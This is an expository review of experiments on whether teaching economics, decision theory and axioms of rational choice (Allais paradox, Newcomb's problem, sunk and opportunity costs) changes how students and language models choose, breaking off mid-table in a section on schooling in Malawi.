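# Does teaching decision theory or economics change what people, and AI systems, choose?

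## The question and how it is tested

Decision theory studies how a person with given aims and incomplete information ought to choose. Its standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Game theory applies the same idea when the outcome also depends on what other people choose. Economics courses teach both, usually with the assumption that people care only about their own payoff.

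Maximising expected utility does not require that last assumption, self-interest. Someone whose only wish is to feed her neighbours can do it too. But the economist Girardi (2024) points out in *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* that nearly all the models in undergraduate textbooks still feature *homo economicus*, a fully rational and wholly self-interested person, so students tend to learn rationality and self-interest together. When an economics course does change what students do, it can be hard to tell which of the two ideas caused the change.

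Since the 1950s, researchers have tested whether learning rules of rational choice changes what people choose, either by teaching people the rules or by finding people who had already studied them. More recently, they have tried the same with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The answer depends a good deal on what a study counts as a change.

### Knowing, endorsing and acting

A student knows a rule if she can state it and work out what it recommends in a new case, which is roughly what an exam tests. She endorses it if she thinks people ought to choose that way. She acts on it if she chooses that way herself when she has to give something up to do so. People often do one of these without the others. A student may calculate correctly that keeping her money out of a common fund would leave her richer, but think that shabby and contribute. Another may agree that money already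 spent shouldn't affect what she does next, but still sit through a bad film because the ticket was expensive. Many people keep their money out of the common fund without ever having heard of game theory.

Researchers can measure knowledge with a quiz, and *stated choice* by asking people what they would or should do. To measure *practised choice*, what people do when the choice has consequences, they need real stakes, normally money. Timothy Taylor, in Conversable Economist's *Maybe Studying Economics Does Not Make You Selfish* (2024), gives a good reason not to rely on questionnaires: a class might make students more willing to admit to selfish motives without changing their behaviour.

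Even experiments that pay real money may not show how economics students behave elsewhere, because most experiments use games that also appear in economics lectures. Frey and Meier (2003) worry that economics students take such an experiment for "an IQ test of sorts", a phrase they borrow from the economist Robert Frank. The students may then play the equilibrium they learned in class (a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice) to show that they know it. The game would then measure something closer to their knowledge than to their willingness to short-change a colleague.

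### The games

The standard test is the public goods game. Five players start with 10 each, and each decides privately how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and shares it equally among all five, regardless of who contributed. If everyone contributes everything, the pot of 50 becomes 100 and each player ends with 20, compared with 10 if nobody contributes. If four players contribute everything and the fifth contributes nothing, the pot of 40 becomes 80 and each share is 16. The fifth player still has her original 10, so she ends with 26. A player who takes a share of the pot without contributing is called a free rider.

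Whatever the others do, a player does better by keeping her units. Each unit she contributes is doubled and split equally among the five players, so she gets back 0.4 and loses 0.6. The group as a whole gains one unit. A situation in which each person gains by not cooperating, but all lose if nobody cooperates, is called a social dilemma.

The prisoner's dilemma is the version for two players. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, used these payoffs in dollars, with your own payoff first:

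| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| You defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns you a dollar more in either column, so decision theorists say that it *dominates* cooperating. Yet two players who both follow this reasoning get $1 each, when they could have had $2 each by both cooperating.

Two other games are about dividing money. In the ultimatum game, a proposer receives a sum, say $10, and offers part of it to a receiver. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as proposed; otherwise both get nothing. A receiver who cares only about money should accept a single cent, and a proposer who expects this should offer only a cent. Frank and colleagues report that in earlier experiments almost nobody played this way. Proposers most often offered half, and receivers turned down most of the very lopsided offers.

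A generous offer in the ultimatum game is ambiguous, since the proposer may be kind or may only fear a refusal. The dictator game removes this ambiguity by giving the receiver no say, so the "dictator" has nothing to gain within the game from being generous.

### Four routes from a course to a choice

Suppose a student cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma before taking a course and defects afterwards. There are at least four explanations.

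If a student defects after taking a course, her goals may have changed, so that she cares less about fairness or the other player's payoff. Or her goals may be the same, but she now expects other people to act selfishly. Expectations matter because many people cooperate conditionally. They are happy to return a favour but dislike being the only one to cooperate. A course that is full of examples of self-interested agents could easily make such a student pessimistic about her partner, and she would then defect even though she is no greedier than before.

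A course may also change a student's sense of what is normal. Girardi calls this an exposure effect. People tend to take up behaviour that they see often and believe to be common, so a term spent studying *homo economicus* might make self-interest look like the ordinary way to behave. This overlaps with pessimism about others, and social-norm theorists deliberately link the two. *The games economists play* (Gerlach, 2017) sets out an account in which a person first classes a situation as a familiar type, then recalls the rule for that type. She prefers to follow the rule if she thinks it is the accepted standard and expects other people to follow it too. A course could change the first step, so that a student who would once have seen a situation as sharing with a stranger now sees it as a textbook problem with a correct answer.

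People follow rules even when they have surprisingly little reason to, which makes this route hard to dismiss. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports online experiments with 14,034 participants, designed to separate intrinsic respect for rules from incentives, social expectations and concern for others. In the baseline experiments, 55 to 70 percent of participants obeyed an arbitrary rule that cost them something to follow. If that many people comply with such a rule, some students will presumably do what a lecturer has just told them a rational player does, whether or not their values have changed.

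Finally, the student may have learned a different decision rule, which is a way of choosing an act given the same goals, beliefs and norms. Before the course, she might have thought, "People who reason as I do will choose as I do, so I had better cooperate." Afterwards, she regards this as a fallacy because her choice doesn't influence anyone else's. The last part of this section discusses the disagreement over whether this reasoning is sound.

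Researchers cannot separate these explanations with an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, because each can lead to defection. They therefore use designs that control for some of them. Frank and colleagues asked students a hypothetical question, with nothing at stake, about what they would do if they knew for certain that their partner would cooperate. A student who would still defect cannot be protecting herself against a defector. The dictator game also rules out this motive, but with real money, because the other player makes no move.

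Gerlach instead measured several of the routes in one experiment. His students divided £12 with a receiver, and a third player could give up £2 to overrule the division. Before anyone made an offer, he asked them how much they expected to be offered. He had them explain their own offers in a few sentences, and two coders who did not know what the students studied noted which explanations mentioned fairness. He asked what a fair division would be only at the end, so that the question could not prompt them to think about fairness earlier. The design separately measures concern with fairness, the idea of what is fair and expectations about others. However, Gerlach admits that a student may settle on her own offer as soon as she has read the instructions and then guess that others will do the same, in which case her choice produced her expectation.

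### Selection and training

Economics students defect more often than other students in several well-known experiments. The gap may be a *selection effect* (the people who chose the training were already different), a *training effect* (the training caused the difference), or both. Economists often call the training effect "indoctrination", a loaded word for what might be a reasonable response to learning.

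The usual way to separate them is to follow students over time. In this table, two groups play the public goods game at the beginning and end of a term. The entries are invented average contributions out of 10.

| | September | December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics students | 4.0 | 3.4 | −0.6 |
| Nutrition students | 5.0 | 4.8 | −0.2 |
| Gap | −1.0 | −1.4 | −0.4 |

The *difference-in-differences* method estimates the training effect by subtracting the change in the untrained group from the change in the trained group. Between September and December, giving fell by 0.6 among the economics students and by 0.2 among the nutrition students, who had studied no economics. Perhaps people give less the second time they play, or in exam season. Subtracting the nutrition students' change from the economics students' change gives an estimated training effect of −0.4. Looking only at the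 economics students would overstate the effect, because it would include the 0.2 drop that happened without training. Comparing the two groups only in December would overstate it more. The economics students gave 1.4 less then, but they already gave 1.0 less in September, which is the selection effect.

With real data researchers usually run it as a regression. Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2019), in *Does Economics Make you Selfish?*, who compared students of intermediate microeconomics with a nutrition class, wrote theirs as

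$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \gamma\,Post_t + \beta\,(Econ_i \times Post_t) + u_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is what student $i$ does at time $t$, and $\alpha_i$ is a constant for each student that accounts for pre-existing differences, including those due to selection. $Post_t$ is 1 at the end of term and 0 at the start, so $\gamma$ is the change shared by all students (−0.2 in the table). $Econ_i$ is 1 for economics students and 0 for the rest, so $\beta$ is the additional change among economics students (−0.4). The last term is noise.

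The method assumes that, without the course, the economics students would have changed by the same amount as the others. Nobody can check this directly, and it may not hold, because economics students also make different friends. Ifcher and Zarghamee (2018), in *The rapid evolution of homo economicus*, mention that some of them get invitations to business fraternities or start buying shares. They also object that people who choose economics may be unusually susceptible to its message. The −0.4 could then be a real effect on the people who enrolled but a bad guide to how the course would affect everybody else.

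Many studies survey students only once, comparing first-year students with those in later years, in economics and in other subjects. Espín, Correa and Ruiz-Villaverde (2021), in *Economics students*, treat a gap between economics students and others in the first year as a sign of selection, and a wider gap in later years as a sign of training. This method is cheap but much weaker than it looks, because the older students are different people from the first-years. As Gerlach notes, economics students could appear to grow more selfish over the years simply because the less selfish ones dropped out, and a single survey cannot rule that out, however much data it collects.

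Random assignment deals with most of these problems at once. If a coin flip decides who gets the lesson, the two groups will be alike on average in their goals, their friends and their susceptibility, and in traits nobody thought to measure. Any later difference between the groups is then due to the lesson or to chance, and researchers can calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. They can also vary the content of the lesson. Ifcher and Zarghamee gave students one of three short texts about game theory, chosen at random, and had them play the same games for money before and after reading. A short text contains far fewer things that might affect a student than a whole degree does.

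Random assignment makes these studies less realistic. Universities do not assign majors at random, so the randomised lessons are brief and the test follows within the hour. Girardi and colleagues suggest that the effects of brief exposure may not last. Such short lessons could also miss an effect that takes years to build up. Randomised experiments and long follow-up studies therefore answer somewhat different questions, and both are useful.

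### Causal and evidential decision theory

Everything so far could be about selfishness. Decision theorists also disagree about something that has no particular connection with it: how the probabilities in the expected utility rule should depend on the act. According to *causal decision theory* (CDT), one should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. According to *evidential decision theory* (EDT), one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. In symbols, with $u(A, S)$ for the value of doing $A$ when the world is in state $S$, an evidential decision theorist maximises

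$$V(A) = \sum_i P(S_i \mid A)\,u(A, S_i)$$

where $P(S_i \mid A)$ is the probability of the state given that one does $A$. A causal decision theorist, in the version that the philosopher David Lewis proposed, maximises

$$U(A) = \sum_i P(K_i)\,u(A, K_i)$$

where each $K_i$ is a full hypothesis about how the things one cares about depend causally on what one does. Its probability stays the same whichever act one is considering.

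In everyday decisions the formulas give the same answer. Studying, for example, is evidence that you will pass an exam because it helps you pass. The formulas give different answers when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. The standard example is *Newcomb's problem*, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You face a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has already guessed what you would do. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. Nothing you do now can change what is in the box.

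For an evidential decision theorist, taking one box makes it 99 percent likely that the million is there:

$$V(\text{one box}) = 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 0 = 990{,}000$$

Taking both makes it 99 percent likely that the opaque box is empty:

$$V(\text{both}) = 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

The evidential calculation strongly favours taking one box. With these payoffs, it favours one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time, so accuracy well below 99 percent would give the same answer.

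A causal decision theorist assigns some probability $q$ to the million being in the box, and $q is the same for both acts because neither act can change what is in the box. Taking one box is then worth $1{,}000{,}000q$, and taking both is worth $1{,}000{,}000q + 1{,}000$. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever the predictor did.

The main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up rich. Wolfgang Schwarz gives the standard reply in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*: people in business class are generally richer than people in economy, but it would be silly to buy a business-class ticket in order to become rich. On this view, one-boxers were lucky in what the boxes contained, and each would have had $1,000 more by taking both. Two-boxers add that a friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both, no matter what she saw. One-boxers reply that people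 who follow this advice nearly always go home with only $1,000. Philosophers have debated the problem for more than fifty years without reaching agreement.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a causal decision theorist can accept that it would be rational, before the predictor makes her guess, to cultivate a disposition to one-box, and still hold that one-boxing is irrational when the time comes to choose. A student who took this view would endorse CDT and have good CDT reasons to train herself not to act on it.

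Newcomb's problem is useful to experimenters because it rules out most other explanations for a choice. Everyone wants the money, and there is no other player to be kind to or to distrust. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) ran a version with real payments. One box held a guaranteed $1, and the other held either $3 or nothing. They told some participants that an AI system had predicted their choice. Over 40 percent of them took only the uncertain box, which Naito and Shirado interpreted as a shift towards evidential reasoning.

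Beliefs still affect the choice here, because participants had to guess how accurate the AI was. With these small stakes, an evidential decision theorist should take one box only if she thinks the predictor is right more than two-thirds of the time. In the study that recorded these guesses, participants told about an AI put its accuracy at about 62 percent on average. Some of the one-boxers therefore seem to have reasoned more loosely than evidential decision theory requires, though the average could hide a wide spread of guesses.

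The same disagreement also arises in the prisoner's dilemma. In the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, you play against a copy of yourself, or someone who thinks much as you do. Suppose the dollar payoffs are those from Frank and colleagues, and you are 80 percent sure that the other player will choose whatever you choose. On the evidential calculation, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.60 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.40, so you should cooperate. On the causal calculation, defecting is worth a dollar more whatever the other player does, so you should defect. A student who learns CDT and believes it might therefore stop cooperating with people like herself without caring about them any less. An experimenter who saw only the defection could easily record it as selfishness.

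### Language models

A user can put a decision rule in the *prompt*, the text given to a language model when it is used. This does not change the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. A developer can instead *fine-tune* an existing model, which changes its weights by training it further on chosen examples, such as essays defending EDT. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. Selection effects are much less of a problem than with students, because an experimenter can start from identical copies of one model and train only some of them.

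## Teaching the rules of rational choice, from 1952

Decision theorists derive the expected utility rule from a few simpler principles, called axioms, about which choices are consistent with each other. Under one axiom, transitivity, someone who chooses A over B and B over C should also choose A over C. Anyone who obeys all the axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, even if she never calculates it. Axioms suit teaching experiments because each takes only a few minutes to explain, and an experimenter can see whether someone has broken one without knowing what that person wants or how much she likes risk.

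### Allais's two questions

In May 1952 the American statistician Leonard Savage presented his axioms at a symposium on risk in Paris. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, describe what happened over lunch. The French economist Maurice Allais, who thought that expected utility theory was wrong, asked Savage to choose between two gambles, and then between two more. Savage later restated them in dollars:

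| | Gamble | Prizes |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Gamble 1 | $500,000 for certain |
| | Gamble 2 | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | Gamble 3 | 11% chance of $500,000, 89% chance of nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Gamble 4 | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 90% chance of nothing |

Many people choose Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, and so did Savage. Gamble 1 makes you rich for certain, and a chance of being richer doesn't seem worth even a small risk of getting nothing. In the second choice, you will probably win nothing either way, so it seems reasonable to try for the much larger prize.

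However, nobody can make both choices and be maximising expected utility. Let $u$ stand for the utility of a prize, and set the utility of winning nothing at 0. (This is harmless, because adding the same amount to every utility changes no comparison.) Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 then means

$$u(500{,}000) > 0.10\,u(2{,}500{,}000) + 0.89\,u(500{,}000)$$

and taking 0.89 of the smaller prize's utility from both sides leaves

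$$0.11\,u(500{,}000) > 0.10\,u(2{,}500{,}000)$$

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means

$$0.10\,u(2{,}500{,}000) > 0.11\,u(500{,}000)$$

which is the exact opposite. Being very cautious or very greedy doesn't help, because no values of $u$ satisfy both inequalities. This is the Allais paradox.

The axiom that the common pattern breaks is *independence*. Suppose you prefer lottery $p$ to lottery $q$. Now mix each of them with the same third lottery $r$, so that you get $p$ or $q$ with probability $\lambda$ (above zero) and $r$ otherwise. Under the independence axiom, you should still prefer the mixture that contains $p$:

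$$p \succ q \;\Rightarrow\; \lambda p + (1-\lambda) r \;\succ\; \lambda q + (1-\lambda) r$$

Allais's gambles are mixtures of this kind. Let $p$ be half a million dollars for certain, and let $q$ be a 10 in 11 chance of two and a half million. Gamble 1 is an 11 percent chance of $p$ and Gamble 2 is an 11 percent chance of $q$, each with an 89 percent chance of half a million otherwise. Gambles 3 and 4 are the same as Gambles 1 and 2, except that the 89 percent chance is of getting nothing. So someone who prefers $p$ should choose Gambles 1 and 3, and someone who prefers $q$ should choose Gambles 2 and 4.

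### How Savage changed his mind

Savage did not give up the axiom. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) he admitted that he had chosen Gambles 1 and 4 and that he still felt drawn to them. He then described another way of looking at the problem, which was to imagine a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
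| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage reasoned that if one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, it makes no difference which gamble he chose in either pair. He could therefore consider only tickets 1 to 11, where the two pairs are identical. In both, he was deciding whether to swap a gift of $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He found that he would rather keep the gift, so he still chose Gamble 1 in the first pair but switched to Gamble 3 in the second. He wrote that in making this switch he had "corrected an error."

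Savage called the idea behind this the sure-thing principle. His example was a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without waiting for the result.

Savage's axiom did not determine which choice he should change. Someone who preferred the ten chances in eleven could have resolved the conflict by switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. Drawing on the philosopher John Broome's work on reasoning, Dietrich and colleagues similarly argue that believing rationality requires your preferences to fit together does not by itself give you a way to make them fit. On their reconstruction, Savage never used his axiom as a premise. He described the gambles differently, noticed what he preferred under the new description, and drew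 his conclusion from that. If they are right, a teacher who only points out that two choices conflict leaves out the useful part of the lesson, which is how to resolve the conflict.

Allais didn't think Savage had anything to correct. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, emphasises that Allais meant the gambles as an argument about "the rational man", not about how real people behave. His view has some merit. If you choose Gamble 2 and draw ticket 1, you lose a fortune that Gamble 1 would have guaranteed. If you lose with Gamble 4, you would probably have lost with Gamble 3 too. Defenders of the axiom can reply that regret over the lost fortune is part of the outcome, so a full description should include it. "Nothing, with bitter regret" is then worse than plain "nothing", and choosing Gambles 1 and 4 breaks no axiom. But an inventive person could use this reply to excuse almost any pair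 of choices.

The economist Itzhak Gilboa has proposed a definition of rationality that moves the dispute from philosophy towards experiment. As Dietrich and colleagues discuss, he calls a way of behaving rational for a person if she doesn't want to change it after seeing an analysis of what she has done. Theorists may reasonably "preach" a theory to people who want to revise their choices once they hear it explained, but it isn't the standard of people who understand it and carry on as before. Not everybody thinks that facts about people's reactions can settle what is rational, but Shafer argued in *Savage Revisited* (1986) that Savage's own case for his axioms depended on empirical assumptions that later research had refuted.

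### Explaining the axiom and asking again

Savage was only one person, and he had written the theory, so the obvious next step was to try the lesson on people with no stake in the theory.

MacCrimmon (1968), in *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, gave about three dozen business executives problems that tend to produce violations of Savage's axioms, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their answers. Some changed their answers to fit the axioms. But the Allais pattern persisted, although defenders of the theory had predicted that it would disappear once people saw what they were doing. These conversations were also a poor way to find out what the executives thought of the axioms, because they were talking to an expert who had just shown them a conflict in their answers.

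In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried to be fairer to Allais. They gave 29 people hypothetical gambles of Allais's type. Those who broke the independence axiom then read an argument like Savage's for obeying it, and those who obeyed it read an argument like Allais's for breaking it. Everyone then chose again. Few people changed their choices, and the Allais pattern was still the most common. The sample was small and the gambles were hypothetical, so the result was weak evidence on its own, but it did much to persuade choice theorists that the pattern was not caused by inattention.

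Economists at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the test with 147 people and real money. Before reading any arguments, 60 of them broke the axiom. After reading Savage's argument, 32 of those 60 switched to obeying it. But 33 of the 87 who had obeyed the axiom broke it after reading Allais's argument, so the number of people breaking it rose from 60 to 61.

That total doesn't show that almost half of the participants switched between obeying and violating the axiom. They could violate it in two ways, which were about equally common at the start. After the arguments, 50 of the 61 violations were the pattern that Allais had defended. Only two of the 87 people who began by obeying the axiom moved to the opposite violation, for which nobody had offered an argument. So people did respond to the explanations, but a good explanation of the opposing view also persuaded some of them.

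### Choosing the axiom first

In all these experiments, the experimenter chose the axiom. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) instead began by finding out which axioms people wanted to follow. Their 110 participants were mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University and earned about $14 each.

The experiment had three stages. In the first, each participant saw a series of rules for choosing between lotteries, shown as simple pictures in which coloured circles stood for lotteries she had not yet seen. For each rule, she decided whether to have the rule applied to a choice or to make that choice herself. Her decision could affect her pay, so it was a little more than an expression of approval.

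Six of the rules were standard axioms, including transitivity, independence and stochastic dominance. Stochastic dominance means that you should choose a lottery that gives you a better chance of beating any given prize. Six more rules were the opposites of these axioms. The opposite of transitivity, for instance, was that someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose C over A. The remaining six were meaningless, and were included to make it less obvious that the others came in pairs.

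The participants next made 33 choices between lotteries, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had taken from earlier research, picking those most likely to produce violations. Finally, each participant saw every case in which her choices conflicted with a rule she had picked. The screen showed the rule and the lotteries side by side, with a neutral note that the rule would have led to a different choice. She could change her lottery choices, drop the rule, do both, or change nothing.

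On average, about 85 percent of people chose to have decisions made for them according to a given axiom, while only about 10 percent chose its opposite. For the independence axiom, the figures were 83 and 14 percent.

People who had picked an axiom were no better at following it than people who had preferred to choose for themselves. The first group broke it 30 percent of the time and the second 24 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Three-quarters of the people who had picked the independence axiom broke it at least once. Participants who broke an axiom they had picked did so within an hour of endorsing it with money at stake, and they did not notice.

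The table shows what they did when they saw the conflict, as percentages of all conflicts with that rule. The last two rows come from a shorter online version with 500 college-educated Americans, which covered only independence.

| | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed lotteries to fit | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 37 | 13 | 47 | 3 |
| Transitivity | 17 | 5 | 66 | 12 |
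| Stochastic dominance | 49 | 21 | 29 | 1 |
| Independence | 47 | 16 | 34 | 3 |
| All six opposites | 33 | 35 | 20 | 11 |
| Independence, online | 40 | 24 | 31 | 5 |
| Opposite of independence, online | 41 | 22 | 31 | 6 |

When people's lottery choices conflicted with an axiom they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit the axiom in 47 percent of cases and gave up the axiom in 13 percent. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the person's own standards, much as Savage said of his own.

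The researchers could not explain over a third of the conflicts because participants did nothing about them, perhaps partly out of fatigue. Participants left 31 percent of conflicts alone the first time they faced one with a given axiom and 40 percent the last time, although that difference could be due to chance. In a separate treatment, participants had to pay $1 to make a choice for themselves, so they picked more rules and faced more conflicts. There, the share left alone rose from 33 to 65 percent, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

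### Were they only being polite?

A student who changes her answer after a researcher points out that it conflicts with an axiom may have been persuaded by the axiom, or she may have guessed what the researcher wanted. This is a serious concern for MacCrimmon's conversations, but less so for Slovic and Tversky's study, where participants read an expert's argument against their choices and mostly ignored it.

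Nielsen and Rehbeck's design reduces the pressure to agree with the researcher. Participants choose the rules themselves, so ignoring one doesn't mean disagreeing with the researcher, and if a rule conflicts with their lottery choices, dropping the rule is as acceptable as changing the choices. The design also includes the opposites of the standard rules, which help measure how readily participants follow any rule to be obliging. A participant who changes her choices to fit transitivity for that reason should be just as willing to change them to fit its opposite.

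For the simplest axioms, people clearly weren't just trying to please the experimenters. Participants changed their lotteries to fit transitivity in 66 percent of conflicts, and never did so for its opposite. Across all the rules, they changed their lotteries to fit the axiom in 47 percent of conflicts and to fit its opposite in 20 percent. Some of the 47 percent is presumably compliance, since people also changed their choices to fit the opposite rules, which were absurd. The few people who picked absurd rules may have been an unusual group, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also looked only at people who had picked both an axiom and its opposite. These people changed their lotteries to fit the axiom in 40 percent of conflicts and to fit the opposite in 19 percent.

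The case for independence, the axiom Savage and Allais were arguing about, is much weaker. In the laboratory, the difference between how people treated independence and how they treated its opposite was small enough to be chance. Online, the last two rows of the table show almost no difference, even though three times as many people had picked independence as had picked its opposite. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that online participants pay less attention and that independence is hard to understand. If so, these participants' revisions are weak evidence of whether they accepted the axiom.

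The online participants also answered ten puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. Among those with below-average scores, 36 percent changed their lotteries to fit the independence axiom and 17 percent dropped the axiom. Among those with above-average scores, 27 percent changed their lotteries and 30 percent dropped the axiom. If people changed their lotteries mainly because of insight, we would expect the better puzzle-solvers to do so more often. Nielsen and Rehbeck are careful not to draw strong conclusions from this correlation. They mention that some people may also change their lotteries because they use a rule as a crutch when a choice is difficult. One participant wrote that the choices she switched were the ones that had troubled her most.

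The experiment also has two gaps as a test of teaching. Participants could not revise choices that already fitted the rule, so it is hard to know how many would have changed their minds simply because someone asked them again. They also revised their choices in the same lotteries they had just got "wrong", with the explanation on the screen. The experiment did not test whether they would follow the axiom in a new problem the next day, which is closer to what a teacher hopes for.

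*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes two approaches to this kind of "preaching": presenting axioms in the abstract and asking people whether they endorse them, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, or confronting people directly with their own choices, as the Osnabrück economists did. The Osnabrück economists also presented Allais's side of the argument, which Nielsen and Rehbeck did not, and this may explain much of the difference in results. There is a persuasive argument for Gambles 1 and 4, and people who hear it quite often accept it, whereas it is hard to think of a persuasive argument for intransitive choices.

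Practice might change people's choices even if a short explanation doesn't. In *A simple test of expected utility theory using professional traders*, List and Haigh (2005) gave a problem like Allais's to students and to traders from the Chicago Board of Trade. Some people in both groups made the pair of choices that expected utility theory rules out, though the traders did so less often. But people who think clearly about odds may be more likely to become traders and to stay in the business, which could explain the difference.

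### Sunk costs and opportunity costs

Introductory economics courses spend more time on two rules about costs than on the independence axiom. Both rules are easier to use in daily life, and nobody has an argument like Allais's that would persuade most people to give them up.

A *sunk cost* is a cost that you can't recover whatever you do next. Suppose you have paid $200 for a year at a gym, with no refunds, and after a month you find that you would much rather run in the park. The $200 is gone whether or not you use the gym, so you should decide by comparing the gym with the park. If you go to the gym "to get your money's worth", you still lose the $200, and you also spend your evenings on exercise you enjoy less.

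An *opportunity cost* is the value of the best alternative you give up. If a shopkeeper owns her building and could rent it out for $2,000 a month, using it for her shop costs her that much, even though she pays no rent and the building may feel free to her. If the shop earns her less than that, renting out the building is a better use of it.

In *Teaching the Use of Cost-Benefit Reasoning in Everyday Life* (1990), Richard Larrick, James Morgan and Richard Nisbett taught university students the sunk-cost rule in a brief lesson with worked examples, and compared them with students who had not had the lesson. The trained students applied the rule more often to new problems, and those who had learned it from examples about money also used it in problems about time. In a telephone survey some weeks later, the trained students reported more everyday behaviour that fitted the rule, such as giving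 up on something they had paid for and weren't enjoying.

That is encouraging, because a lesson usually has to last more than an hour to be useful, and most of the experiments with axioms did not test for longer than that. The telephone survey still has the weakness that Taylor saw in questionnaires on selfishness, since the lesson may only have made students more willing to mention abandoning a bad purchase. A stricter test would be to observe what trained students do with a ticket they have paid for.

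*Who Uses the Normative Rules of Choice?* (1993), by the same three researchers, looked at people with much more training. The researchers asked academics and students about their reasoning and everyday decisions. Economists used cost-benefit rules more than academics in other fields did, and they were more willing to abandon things that were going badly. Academics who reasoned this way tended to have higher salaries, and students who did tended to have higher grades and test scores.

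Larrick and colleagues took this as support for the rules themselves, reasoning that if following a rule is good for people, those who follow it should be more successful, and more able people should be quicker to adopt it. But the correlation with test scores also makes it harder to attribute the habit to economics courses. Able students may find the rules for themselves and also be more likely to study economics. Higher pay might come from ability or from working in a well-paid field. The short lesson of 1990 is better evidence that teaching has an effect, because the researchers provided the training themselves. The 1993 survey mostly shows that people who have known the theory for years have the habit.

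### The concert question

Economists who use these rules in their own lives should at least be able to answer an exam question about them. In *Do Economists Recognize an Opportunity Cost When They See One?* (2005), Paul Ferraro and Laura Taylor tested this by giving a multiple-choice question to 199 professional economists at the profession's main annual US conference.

You have won a free ticket to an Eric Clapton concert, which you can't resell. Bob Dylan is playing the same night, and his concert is your next-best alternative. A Dylan ticket costs $40, and you would be willing to pay up to $50 to see him on any given day. There are no other costs. What is the opportunity cost of seeing Clapton: $0, $10, $40 or $50?

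Ferraro and Taylor's answer was $10. By going to see Clapton, you give up an evening worth $50 to you but keep the $40 you would have spent on it, so you lose $10 of benefit. Only 21.6 percent of the economists chose this answer, the least popular of the four. If they had picked at random, about 25 percent would have got it right.

Undergraduates did even worse, and studying economics did not seem to help. Of those who had taken an economics course, 7.4 percent answered $10, compared with 17.2 percent of those who had not. Ferraro and Taylor thought that economics teachers were failing to get across a central idea of their subject.

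Joel Potter and Shane Sanders disagreed in *Do Economists Recognize an Opportunity Cost When They See One? A Dismal Performance or an Arbitrary Concept?* (2012), arguing that economists do not share one exact definition of opportunity cost and that the other answers are defensible under definitions that some economists use. For example, an economist who defines opportunity cost as the full value of the alternative would say $50. She would then count the $40 she saves as a benefit of seeing Clapton instead of subtracting it from the cost.

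Both ways of counting the opportunity cost lead to the same decision. Suppose that seeing Clapton is worth $15 to you. If the opportunity cost is $10, you gain $5 by going. If it is $50, the benefits of going are $15 of music plus $40 saved, or $55, so you still gain $5. An economist could therefore get Ferraro and Taylor's question wrong and still always choose the right concert.

Their result is therefore mainly evidence about whether economists agree on what "opportunity cost" means. It is not good evidence that economists ignore opportunity costs in practice, and it doesn't contradict the earlier survey. To test whether people ignore them, an experimenter would have to vary the price of the Dylan ticket and see which concert people chose. Still, the students' scores are some evidence against the view that a course at least leaves students with a clear definition.

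### A year of schooling in Malawi

The lessons so far each taught a particular rule. In a 2018 *Science* paper, *The role of education interventions in improving economic rationality*, Hyuncheol Bryant Kim, Syngjoo Choi and colleagues asked whether ordinary schooling makes people's choices more rational, even if nobody teaches them decision theory.

They studied a programme in Malawi that gave girls in secondary school a year of financial support for their education. They assigned the support at random. The support reduced absences and dropouts and raised scores on a qualifying exam. Four years later, the researchers had the young women make a series of choices and scored how consistent the choices were.

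The score is based on revealed preference. If you buy one basket of goods when you could have afforded another, you reveal that you like the first at least as much. If the other basket would have left you with money to spare, you must like the first one more. A set of choices is inconsistent if it reveals that you prefer A to B and also B to A.

In an invented example, a shopper has $10 to spend each day. On Monday apples cost $1 and loaves cost $2, and on Tuesday the prices are swapped.

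| | Buys | Spends | What the other day's basket would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|
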